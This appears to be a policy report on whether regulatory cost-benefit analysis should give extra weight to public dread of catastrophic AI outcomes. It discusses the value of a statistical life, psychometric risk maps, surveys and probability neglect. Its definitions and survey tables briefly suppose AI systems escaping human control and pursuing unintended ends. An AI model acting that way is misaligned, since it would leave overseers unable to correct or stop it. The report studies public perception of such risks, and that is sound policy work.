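# Should Dread of Catastrophic AI Outcomes Count in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis?

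## What dread, catastrophe aversion and cost-benefit analysis mean

When a government agency considers a safety rule, it usually compares the rule's total costs and benefits in money. Economists call this cost-benefit analysis, and for a safety rule the benefit is mostly deaths avoided. People fear some hazards, such as nuclear accidents and cancer, far more than the number of deaths would explain. Psychologists use the word dread for the degree to which a hazard strikes people as terrifying, uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many at once. Whether cost-benefit analysis should count dread is a long-standing dispute in risk regulation. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence because some of the outcomes people fear from AI would be very large disasters.

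Suppose an agency is drafting a rule that would require developers of the most powerful AI models to test them and guard them against theft. In this imaginary example, compliance would cost $300 million a year. The agency's analysts estimate that the rule would lower the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills 10,000 people from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, which would prevent an average of 20 deaths a year. If the agency values preventing each death at $10 million, the benefit is $200 million a year, or $100 million less than the cost. Officials may still think this calculation leaves something out, because the rule would save nobody in most years but in a very rare year would save 10,000 people from a catastrophe that much of the public dreads. Should the agency count the benefit as more than $200 million because the deaths would come all at once, or because people dread them?

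In this report, "catastrophic AI outcome" covers both misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person or group uses AI to do harm on a mass scale, for example by designing a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. At the extreme, either might lead to human extinction, which would also prevent any later generations from existing. How likely these outcomes are and how much it is worth to avoid them are separate questions.

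### How the analysis works and who requires it

A cost-benefit analysis starts by stating the problem and why markets or existing laws have not solved it. Analysts then list the options, always including doing nothing, and estimate what each would change. They convert these changes into money, subtract costs from benefits, and describe in words whatever they could not convert. The White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, advises them to aim for the option with the greatest net benefits while considering who gains and who loses.

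Much of cost-benefit analysis is disciplined guesswork. The legal scholar Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, gives the example of a regulation that might save as many as eighty lives a year or as few as none, with a best estimate of twenty-five. The conversions into money can look odd. When he wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued a case of chronic bronchitis at $260,000 and a lost day of work at $83.

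In the United States, the duty to do cost-benefit analysis rests mainly on *Executive Order #12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of the alternatives, including not regulating, and to adopt a rule only after a "reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews every "significant" rule before publication. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or if it raises novel legal or policy issues, so an AI safety rule would probably qualify whatever its cost. The order originally left out independent regulatory agencies, but a later order, published in the Federal Register in 2025, extended the review to them.

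The duty to analyze costs and benefits applies to agencies, so Congress can pass an AI law without any such analysis. A statute can also override the duty. The Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental law that explicitly calls for formal cost-benefit analysis, according to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. The air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act forbid such analysis.

Regulatory practice has also drifted from the order recently. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026), the economists Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi point out that the second Trump administration left the order in force but told agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. They argue that this has agencies compare costs with cost savings instead of with benefits. In January 2026 the EPA went further and issued a rule on gas turbine emissions without putting a money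 value on its health benefits. The debate over dread assumes that agencies count the deaths a rule would prevent, which is now less certain.

The UK Treasury's policy appraisal manual, the *Green Book*, directs departments to weigh the costs and benefits of their options to society as a whole. The European Commission prepares an impact assessment for proposals likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, though it need not express all of those effects in monetary terms.

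How dread can influence regulation depends partly on how much the result of a cost-benefit analysis should bind officials. Sunstein distinguishes a strict approach, in which agencies regulate only when benefits exceed costs, from a looser one that treats the result as a presumption and a still looser one that treats it as one consideration among several. Under the strict approach dread counts only if it is quantified, while under the other two officials can leave it out of the calculation and still consider it when they decide.

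### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million in the AI example is a value of a statistical life, or VSL: the money people together give up for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. The EPA explains it with a group of 100,000 people. Each of them would pay, on average, $100 to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group that reduction means one fewer death on average, since 100,000 people times 1/100,000 is one. Together they would pay 100,000 times $100, which is $10 million. The same figure comes from dividing what one person pays by the change in that person's risk:

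VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for small changes in risk, scaled up. A VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone in the group would pay $10 million to stay alive, or thinks anyone else's life is worth that sum.

Estimates of the VSL come mostly from wages. In an example from Sunstein's *The value of a statistical life* (2013), workers get $900 extra for taking on a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $9 million. Researchers also ask people in surveys what they would pay, which lets them isolate a particular risk, though the answers are hypothetical. The early wage studies Sunstein lists gave values from $0.7 million to $16.3 million, so the VSL is much less certain than its use in official calculations suggests. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic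 Analysis* (2021), in the version in effect from March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the 20 deaths in the AI example come to $284 million, and the rule still narrowly fails the cost-benefit test.

If 20 expected deaths a year are spread evenly over some 340 million Americans, each person's annual risk is about 1 in 17 million. At a VSL of $10 million, the average American would pay about 59 cents a year to eliminate that risk, less than the AI rule's cost of about 88 cents per person. The VSL reflects only this small individual risk, even though the disaster itself would be enormous.

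### Two hazards with the same expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes. The analysts computed it when they expressed the risk of a rare disaster as 20 deaths a year. A simple comparison shows what it omits.

Suppose a region of one million people faces two hazards. One is certain to kill 100 of them this year. The other has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 and a 99% chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases, so at $10 million a death, an agency should spend up to $1 billion to remove either hazard. If everyone in the region is equally exposed, each person also has the same 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from each hazard. Someone who cared only about their own survival would therefore have no reason to pay more to remove the second hazard, and a value of a statistical life (VSL) based on such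 payments would give the same value to removing either one.

Yet the first hazard is certain to take someone from 100 families, while the second will very likely kill nobody but may kill one person in every hundred in the region. An ordinary analysis can already account for part of that difference. Ten thousand deaths in one event might overwhelm hospitals and wreck the local economy, leading to further deaths, and a complete analysis would include these additional harms. A person who still prefers the hazard whose deaths are less bunched together, even when all the harms are counted and the totals match, shows catastrophe aversion. The opposite preference, catastrophe acceptance, is also understandable, since the second hazard offers a 99% chance that nobody dies.

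Dread and catastrophe aversion are different, but they are easy to confuse because the capacity to kill many at once is part of what makes people dread a hazard. People greatly dread cancer, which kills its victims one by one, while a heat wave can kill thousands without frightening anyone very much.

### What "counting dread" can mean

People who want dread to count in the AI example may be asking for quite different changes to the sum.

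The most literal proposal is to count fear itself as a harm and relief from it as a benefit, as with pain. Anxiety about AI makes people's lives worse now, whether or not a disaster ever comes. If 50 million people would each pay $2 a year for the peace of mind the rule brings, the agency can add $100 million a year to the rule's benefits, and the rule breaks even. This works only if people are afraid and the rule calms them. A rule that removed the danger without anyone hearing of it would have no benefit of this kind.

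Another proposal is a dread premium, which is any extra value placed on avoiding a death because its cause is dreaded. Sunstein gives the example of a person who will pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in a car crash but $100 to avoid the same risk of dying of cancer. A uniform $75 for both would make that person overpay for road safety and get too little protection from cancer. US agencies generally use a single VSL for all risks. The EPA has considered a "cancer differential", which would cover the long illness as well as the dread, but Sunstein treats it as an open question whether the studies support one. If people would pay 50% more to avoid dying in an AI disaster than in an ordinary accident, avoiding each of the 20 deaths is worth $15 million and the AI rule breaks even. This can hold even if nobody worries about AI day to day, as long as people mind that way of dying more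 than others when they think about it. An agency that applied the premium and also added a sum for anxiety would risk counting the same feeling twice, since people who pay more to avoid a dreaded death may be paying partly for relief from worry.

Dread can also serve as evidence of what the public values. Sunstein's 2005 essay reviews a book by Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, critics of cost-benefit analysis who take this view. Drawing on the psychologist Paul Slovic, they argue that ordinary people are not simply bad at estimating risk. Experts attend to the number of deaths, whereas most people also care whether a risk is involuntary, uncontrollable, irreversible or unfairly distributed. Ackerman and Heinzerling think the United States was right to respond to the attacks of September 11, 2001 out of proportion to the roughly 3,000 deaths, though car accidents killed some 43,500 people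 a year. On their approach, regulators should give weight to the feature of a hazard that provokes fear, such as the fact that most people never agreed to bear the risks of advanced AI, and that feature would matter just as much if everybody felt calm. But it is hard to know what a given fear is evidence of. Sunstein grants that people's considered judgments as citizens may override what they would pay as consumers, but he also thinks people are prone to both hysteria and neglect, and he values cost-benefit analysis partly as a corrective. A person may dread AI because they object to having the risk imposed on them or because they have the odds wrong, and the two are hard to tell apart in a poll.

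Finally, an agency might build catastrophe aversion into the calculation by giving large losses more than proportional weight, so that 10,000 deaths in one event count for more than 10,000 separate deaths. If it treats the AI disaster as equal to 15,000 separate deaths, the gain rises to $300 million, the same as with the dread premium. But the justification here is the size of the loss, regardless of how anyone feels about it. The weighting would therefore apply equally to a dam failure that nobody dreads, and it would not raise the value of preventing cancer deaths, which occur separately.

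### When the probabilities are missing

All of these adjustments assume the agency knows that the rule would cut the chance of disaster by 2 in 1,000. For AI, that may be the least certain number in the calculation, since there is no long record of AI catastrophes to estimate it from. If the true reduction is 1 in 10,000, the rule saves one expected life a year, worth $10 million, and costs thirty times that. If it is 1 in 100, the rule saves 100 expected lives a year, worth $1 billion, which is more than three times its cost. An error of that size would change the result far more than a dread premium of one half.

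Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign them any probabilities. It has some connection with public fear, because people also react to what psychologists call unknownness, or how new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood a hazard seems. But the difficulty would remain even if neither the regulator nor the public felt any fear. Sunstein, who otherwise defends cost-benefit analysis, accepts that agencies cannot carry it out without probabilities. He suggests that they might then do well to follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The judge Richard Posner, whose book on catastrophe Sunstein discusses in the same essay, holds instead that regulators most need a disciplined attempt at numbers when risks are catastrophic, because people tend to ignore very unlikely disasters.

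## How AI scores on dread and unknownness beside nuclear and genetic technology

Any proposal to give dread extra weight in an AI rule assumes that people dread AI, and dread it more than other hazards that kill as many people. Psychologists have been able to check such assumptions since the 1970s using the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on fixed scales and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings. Nuclear power and DNA technology, an older name for genetic engineering, became its standard examples of feared technologies. Researchers have rated AI much less often, and their results depend a good deal on how they described AI to participants.

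### How ratings become a map

The method grew out of attempts to measure how much risk society accepts. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this by comparing accident figures with the benefits of each activity. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. They had members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses rate 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power.

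Researchers still use much the same scales. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, had people give each hazard a number from 1 to 7 on nine of them:

- whether people run the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or after a delay
- whether the people exposed know about the risk
- whether science knows about it
- whether the person exposed can control it
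- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or have great dread of it
- how fatal its consequences are

The question about calm and dread is only one of the nine, whereas the dimension called dread combines several of them.

People also rate how risky each hazard is overall. *Semantic Accounts of Risk Perception*, a set of talk slides by Hussain, Mata and Wulff, gives the range as −100 (safe) to +100 (risky), with chess, dogs and nuclear power as example items. Researchers can use these ratings to test which of the nine scales correlate with overall perceived risk.

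The researchers then average the answers, giving each hazard nine mean scores. Averaging hides disagreement. If half the raters give AI a 1 for dread and the other half give it a 7, its mean score is 4, the same as if everyone were mildly uneasy.

Factor analysis reduces the nine scores to two or three. It works because the scales move together: hazards that score high for fatality also tend to score high for dread, so a single number can stand in for both. Hussain and colleagues used a version called principal component analysis. It starts by putting every scale on a common footing:

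z = (the hazard's mean rating − the average rating of all hazards) ÷ the standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the hazards differ on that scale. The analysis then looks for nine weights, one for each scale, that spread the hazards out as widely as possible when the weighted scores are added up:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

The first dimension is the weighted sum of the scales that spreads the hazards out most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. The second dimension is the weighted sum that spreads the hazards out most while being uncorrelated with the first. The researchers then look at which scales have large weights in each dimension and choose a name to match, such as "dread" or "unknownness".

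The formula scores each hazard relative to the others on the same list, so AI's position on the map depends on which hazards a study includes. Suppose AI averages 6 on the scale from calm to dread, while all the hazards on the list average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. AI's standardized score is then 2, which is very high. If the study added enough wars, diseases and violent crimes to raise the average to 5, and the standard deviation stayed at 1, AI's score would drop to 1 even though nobody had changed their mind about AI. A researcher comparing AI with nuclear power therefore can't simply copy a point from one study's map onto another's.

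### Where nuclear power and DNA technology fell

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) contains the best-known map, which plots 81 hazards with dread increasing from left to right and unknownness from bottom to top. Bicycles are at the bottom left because people find them neither frightening nor mysterious. Microwave ovens are at the top left and handguns at the bottom right. Nuclear power is far to the right, among the most dreaded hazards, and above the middle for unknownness. It had already scored at or near the worst end of almost every scale in the 1978 study.

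DNA technology was not on the 1978 list. On the 1987 map it lies near the top because people saw it as new and poorly understood, but its dread score is only moderately above the middle. Nuclear power falls in the same corner of the map, among hazards that people find both frightening and unfamiliar, but it stands out for dread rather than unknownness.

That difference matters for policy because Slovic found that the more dread a hazard evoked, the more people wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated. Unknownness was much more weakly linked to both wishes. Slovic thought regulators should heed these wishes, though whether the dread behind them is well founded is a separate dispute. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which dread and unknownness predict whether people accept a technology and whether they support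 regulating it.

Slovic's results suggest strong public demand for strict AI rules if people see AI the way they saw nuclear power, but give less reason to expect it if they see AI mainly as new and puzzling, as they saw genetic technology.

### AI and nuclear energy in the Basel Risk Norms

The most direct way to compare AI with nuclear technology is to have the same people rate both on the same scales. Hussain and colleagues did this in the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 hazards that includes "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear energy".

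They started from 10,351 nouns and verbs and kept those that human judges, helped by software that measures similarity of meaning, thought could count as a risk. They then recruited two groups of English speakers online. In one group, 1,506 people each rated the overall riskiness of 100 hazards. In the other, 2,360 people each rated 20 hazards on all nine scales. Each hazard therefore received about 150 ratings of overall riskiness and about 47 ratings on each of the nine scales.

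The article's text does not give separate scores for AI, nuclear energy or genetic technology. Hussain and colleagues studied how well different methods predict risk perception in general, so they report results for the whole list and put the individual ratings in a public data repository. Their published results therefore do not settle whether people dread AI more or less than nuclear energy, but they do bear on whether dread and unknownness are the right things to compare.

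In the classic account, dread and unknownness are two largely independent dimensions. In the Basel ratings, the first two dimensions together account for almost 80% of the variation in the nine scales, but the second explains only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, so the first must account for something like 70% by itself. The first dimension includes dread and fatality, as Slovic would have predicted, but also much of what should have belonged to unknownness. The scales for how new a hazard is and how well people know it are at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second. Hussain and colleagues conclude that splitting risk perception into dread and unknownness may oversimplify it.

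One likely reason is the choice of hazards. Fischhoff and Slovic mostly compared technologies and activities, and among those, new and mysterious things stand out from old and familiar ones. A list of a thousand hazards drawn from everyday vocabulary contains far more things that are simply bad. Dread and unknownness could therefore describe how people compare technologies but not how they see danger in general. Since AI is a technology, the two dimensions may still suit it better than the Basel result suggests, but their scores may not measure two separate things. An agency that gave extra weight to each might count some of the same unease twice.

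The nine scales together explained about 82% of the differences in how risky people found the 1,004 hazards. When Hussain and colleagues added information from a database of free associations, which records the words that come to mind when people hear a cue word, the share rose to 91%. What the scales had missed included emotional tone and how common or familiar the word itself is. A premium based only on the nine scales would miss these influences. An agency would have to decide whether to include them, and it is hard to see why a death should count for more because the word for its cause is rare.

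For AI, the date of the survey is a bigger problem. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings on October 10, 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT. The people who rated "artificial intelligence" were mostly rating something they had read about or seen in films. More than a billion people now use AI, and some of what the raters considered unknown about it in 2022 must have become familiar. Experience might have lowered dread or raised it. The 2022 ratings could serve as a baseline, and with about 47 raters per hazard, having people rate AI, nuclear energy and gene editing again would cost very little.

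### Generative AI among everyday digital threats

In April 2025, after AI tools had become common at work, Carbone and colleagues surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, on seven digital threats: malware, phishing, identity theft, theft of login credentials, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet, and generative AI. Each person rated how risky each threat was overall and then answered nine questions, five about dread and four about unknownness.

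Generative AI was the only threat to score high on both dread and unknownness, as nuclear power and DNA technology do on Slovic's map. Most of the other threats scored high on dread but low on unknownness. For example, people apparently find identity theft alarming but feel they understand it.

Overall, though, the workers rated generative AI and browsing the internet as the two least risky threats on the list. Theft of credentials, identity theft and malware scored close to the maximum. This is odd if dread drives perceived risk, and Carbone and colleagues did find that, for each of the seven threats, people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. One explanation is that people judge overall risk partly by how likely they are to be harmed. Most people have received phishing emails, and few can point to a harm they have suffered from generative AI. Another is that dread was moderate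 for all seven threats, so the label "high dread" describes only where AI falls among a set of office hazards.

Carbone and colleagues' survey described generative AI as technology that creates original images, texts or videos, and named ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DALL·E as examples. The description did not mention pandemics or loss of control. The questions about dread asked whether few or many people are exposed to a hazard, but not whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The results are a fair measure of how people feel about chatbots, but much less so of how they feel about catastrophic AI outcomes, for which a regulator might consider a dread premium.

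Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups, ranging from people who worried a lot about everything to people who worried about very little. The groups overlap considerably, so they are better read as tendencies than as types. The clearest result was that generative AI was the least familiar threat in all four, even in the groups with more IT workers and more confidence in their own expertise. If this holds more widely, AI in 2025 resembled DNA technology more than nuclear power, because it differed from other hazards mainly in how little people felt they understood it. But the sample was small and made up entirely of Italian workers, and the list of threats included neither nuclear power nor DNA technology.

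### Extinction, surveillance and everything between

"AI" is also a much broader term than "nuclear power". It covers photo apps, self-driving cars, chatbots, autonomous weapons and hypothetical systems that might kill everyone. A mean score for "AI" therefore averages ratings of whichever of these respondents had in mind.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) divided AI into 71 short scenarios, each about something it might do or cause within ten years. They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios, so each scenario received roughly 230 public ratings and 25 expert ratings. On scales from −100 to +100, people rated how likely the scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive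 or negative they would consider it if it came true.

| Scenario | Public: likelihood | Public: risk | Public: value | Experts: likelihood | Experts: risk | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −43 | −76 | 31 | −81 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | 57 | −46 | −24 | 44 | −51 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −12 | 39 | −43 | −47 | 23 | −78 |
| AI supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −51 | 61 | 65 | −67 |
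| AI destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −34 | 57 | 46 | 3 |

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion analysis of the public's ratings alone, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found that people considered misuse by criminals, surveillance of private life, and AI determining warfare the three riskiest scenarios. People rated the destruction of humanity well below all three.

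These ratings do not show that Germans would prefer extinction to surveillance, because people probably fold likelihood into their answers about risk, and respondents thought extinction within ten years unlikely. The pattern is sharper among the experts, who gave extinction a very negative value, a very low likelihood and a modest risk score. Their answers resemble a calculation of expected harm, though nobody asked participants to make one. Across all 71 scenarios, however, likelihood and risk were not significantly related in the public's answers, so likelihood may not fully explain the risk ratings.

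The value scores are harder to explain. People were asked to assume that the scenario came true, so its likelihood should not have mattered. Yet the public scored the end of humanity at −43, less negative than surveillance at −51 or criminal misuse at −66. That ranking makes little sense as a considered judgment, and many people were probably reacting quickly to a sentence that struck them as far-fetched. Brauner and colleagues describe the ratings as emotional responses to brief, imaginary scenarios more than careful weighing of outcomes. A survey in which people rate extinction as less bad than surveillance gives regulators a poor basis for calculating how much more an AI catastrophe should count.

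Loss of control is a partial exception. The public gave it a risk score of 57, one of the higher scores in the table, and thought it more likely than not to happen, while experts thought it unlikely. It comes closest in the survey to being both feared and expected among the catastrophic outcomes an AI rule might try to prevent.

Brauner and colleagues did not ask about dread or unknownness, so their scores cannot be placed on Slovic's map. Perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk in the public's overall opinion of AI, and about three times as much in the experts'. The experts also saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. Surveys of dread alone leave out perceived benefit, although a cost-benefit analysis would normally count the technology's benefits separately.

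Other research also finds that people do not worry most about the most dramatic outcomes. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments by political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

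Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms. Their results also mean that a high level of worry about AI cannot be taken as a high level of dread of AI catastrophe. If an agency adopted the 50% dread premium from the imaginary AI rule based on surveys in which people said AI worried them, it would be using people's fear of losing their jobs to raise the value of preventing a pandemic. The experiments also show that headlines affect people's fear of catastrophe, so a premium set in one year might look wrong the next.

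### What the polls add

Polls cover far more people than psychometric studies, and some are recent. But they measure only general concern, so they cannot show whether people are concerned because AI seems terrifying (dread) or because it seems unfamiliar (unknownness).

Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They found that 48.6% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% thought so for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. This gap matters for cost-benefit analysis because the value of a statistical life reflects only personal risk. Someone who thinks AI threatens society but not them personally may pay little for their own protection and still want the government to act, so an analysis based on personal payments could miss much of what worries people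 about AI.

Eom and colleagues asked the same questions about generative AI, and the share who saw it as very or extremely risky for society fell to 40.3%. They had described AI in general with examples such as self-driving cars and film recommendations, and had mentioned its use by the military and the police. They described generative AI as a tool that creates text, images or music. Changing the description moved the answer by eight points, so no single figure should be treated as the level of fear of AI.

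Surveys from different countries are also hard to compare. In the American survey, the youngest adults were the most likely to see AI as very or extremely risky for society (57.4% of those aged 18 to 25, against 44.1% of those 65 and over). In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, older people saw more risk. The German respondents rated how risky many scenarios were for themselves, so the two results may not conflict, but they rule out any simple claim about which generation fears AI more. Political party made almost no difference in the United States, where between 47% and 50% of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike saw AI as very or extremely risky for society.

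More recent polls suggest that concern is widespread and fairly stable. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited or more concerned. Pew found that 52% felt more concerned, 9% felt more excited and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%, so the change is within the margin of error. Because the question is about daily life, respondents were probably not thinking about extinction when they answered.

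Few polls compare AI directly with nuclear technology, and those that do mostly concern weapons. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, cites a 2023 poll in which people chose from a list of possible threats. About 55% picked nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI or robots. A list may prompt people to pick dangers they would never have thought of. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked Americans to name the most likely causes of human extinction without a list, only about 7% mentioned AI. These polls show that AI was far from the public's leading fear in 2023, but they don't measure fear of nuclear power, which is the technology on Slovic's map and a different kind of hazard from nuclear war.

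Americans have since become more familiar with the idea that AI might escape human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes this as an increasingly pressing concern that used to belong to science fiction. It reports a poll published in October 2026 in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Wanting a slower pace is close to what Slovic measured when he asked people whether they wanted risks reduced.

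The strongest sign of support for government action comes from the same poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), in which about eight in ten adults say the US government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. This could be the demand for regulation that dread predicts. But about as many want the government to prioritize protecting American workers, and losing a job is a familiar harm, not a deadly catastrophe. Support for regulating AI may therefore come as much from ordinary worries about work as from dread.

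## The view that only expected harm should count

The simplest way to treat dread is to leave it out. An agency would value every death a rule prevents at the same rate, whatever its cause, and add nothing for fear or for deaths that come all at once. Officials drafting the AI rule would then not need to know whether people's worry about AI is dread of catastrophe or concern about their jobs, which can't be determined from the surveys anyway. Few writers hold this view in its pure form. Even Sunstein (2002), whose *Probability Neglect* is the source of its best-known argument, accepts a rule that mainly calms people if the relief is worth the cost. But anyone who wants to give dread separate weight has to answer the arguments for the pure version.

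### What a premium costs in lives

Suppose an agency applies the 50% dread premium, valuing the prevention of a death at $15 million in an AI disaster and $10 million anywhere else. It will accept an AI rule that costs $14 million per expected death prevented and reject a road safety rule that costs $11 million per death. Spending $308 million on the AI rule prevents 22 expected deaths, six fewer than the 28 the road rule would have prevented for the same money. Someone who counts only expected harm will ask why dying in an ordinary car crash should make those six people's lives count for less.

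The comparison is clearest when one budget pays for both measures, as when a government chooses between buying vaccines and repairing roads. Most regulation is not funded that way. AI developers would pay for the AI rule, and if the agency dropped it, the money would not go to crash barriers. The premium would instead displace whatever else the developers and their customers would have done with the money, most of which would not have saved lives.

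Sometimes, though, a response to a dreaded risk itself causes deaths. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that if airport security leads people to drive instead of flying, more of them may die, because flying is much safer. They also discuss how a public outcry pushed the Bush administration into accepting a limit of 10 parts per billion on arsenic in American drinking water. One estimate put the yearly cost of that limit at 86 cents a household in districts with more than a million households and $163 in districts with a few hundred. People in both kinds of district presumably found arsenic equally alarming, but an analyst comparing costs with deaths prevented would set a much stricter limit in the large ones.

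### Probability neglect

Sunstein's main objection to dread is that it causes what he calls probability neglect. When a hazard stirs strong emotions, people react to how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. A regulator who copies the public's reaction therefore leaves out probability, which is half of the expected-harm calculation.

The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, while others imagined some chance of losing $20. Both groups said what they would pay to avoid taking part. When the chance of losing $20 rose from 1% to 99%, the median payment rose from $1 to $18, roughly in line with the odds. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10, yet people who faced a certain shock offered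 about $20. Going from a 99% chance of a shock to certainty therefore raised payments more than going from 1% to 99%.

Sunstein tried the idea on a real regulatory problem, first with law students at the University of Chicago and then, with Zeckhauser, at Harvard in 2008. They asked students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read that the risk was 1 in 100,000 and others that it was 1 in 1,000,000. Half the groups read only that the disease was cancer, while the others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The last column shows the value of a statistical life (VSL) that each Harvard group's answers imply:

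| Description | Risk eliminated | Mean payment | Median payment | Implied VSL (from mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $100 | $24 million |
| Plain | 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $25 | $59 million |
| Vivid | 1 in 100,000 | $250 | $100 | $25 million |
| Vivid | 1 in 1,000,000 | $212 | $200 | $212 million |

A tenfold difference in risk changed the mean payment about fourfold when the description was plain and hardly at all when it was vivid. The Chicago medians showed the same pattern, at $25 and $100 for the plain description and $100 at both risk levels for the vivid one.

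It would be reasonable to pay more to avoid a more painful death, but if that were the reason, the vivid description should have raised payments for both risks by about the same proportion. At Harvard it raised the mean payment by 4% for the larger risk and more than tripled it for the smaller one. An agency that based its dread premium on these answers could justify almost any figure by choosing which probability to ask about. That is a serious problem for AI regulation, because the imaginary AI rule removes a risk of only 1 in 17 million for each American, far smaller than any risk the students considered.

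The study is small, with 13 to 20 students in each Harvard group, and the answer card may have exaggerated the effect. Students had to choose among $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400 and "$800 or more". If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10, which was not an option on the card.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein then ran a test with real stakes. They asked each student in the Harvard class how much money they would demand to accept an electric shock, and said the experiment would go ahead if that price was below what the experimenters were willing to pay. For a shock right after class, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. The groups were again small and a few students named enormous sums, so the odds may have made some difference, but the effect of a hundredfold change in probability should have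 been easy to see.

Not all of the findings have held up. Rottenstreich and Hsee also claimed that people are more drawn to an emotionally appealing prize, like the kiss of the title, when it is uncertain than when it is guaranteed. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated earlier psychology experiments with many groups of people, tested this claim. It found a tiny effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, where 0.2 counts as small), according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The project did not test the claim about shocks, but both claims came from the same theory. However, Makani et al. (2024) cite six laboratory papers, including the original, in which people made worse decisions about emotional outcomes than about unemotional ones. In one of them, Swiss students considered side effects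 of a medicine, such as memory loss, and the researchers constructed the choices using each student's own valuation of the side effects. That makes it less likely that the students simply cared more about memory loss than about money. Probability neglect probably exists, but the shock experiment alone is weak evidence for it.

People also neglect probability when a hazard is not dreaded. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000, and another in which people valued cutting the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 only 20% more than cutting it by 4 in 100,000. If people's payments barely respond to the size of a risk, surveys give an unreliable VSL for ordinary deaths as well, which is a problem for defenders of expected harm. Agencies can partly avoid this problem by using wage data,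 since employers and workers have money at stake.

### Action bias and its opposite

When emotion makes people ignore the odds, they also want something done. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call this action bias, a tendency to take precautions that no plausible estimate of the probabilities would support. They expect it to be strongest where the person who acts can claim credit, as politicians can after a frightening event. In the summer of 2001, news reports of shark attacks led to new legislation in Florida, though there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. In October 2002, when a sniper was shooting people around Washington, some residents probably increased their overall risk of death by driving long distances to buy gasoline in Virginia.

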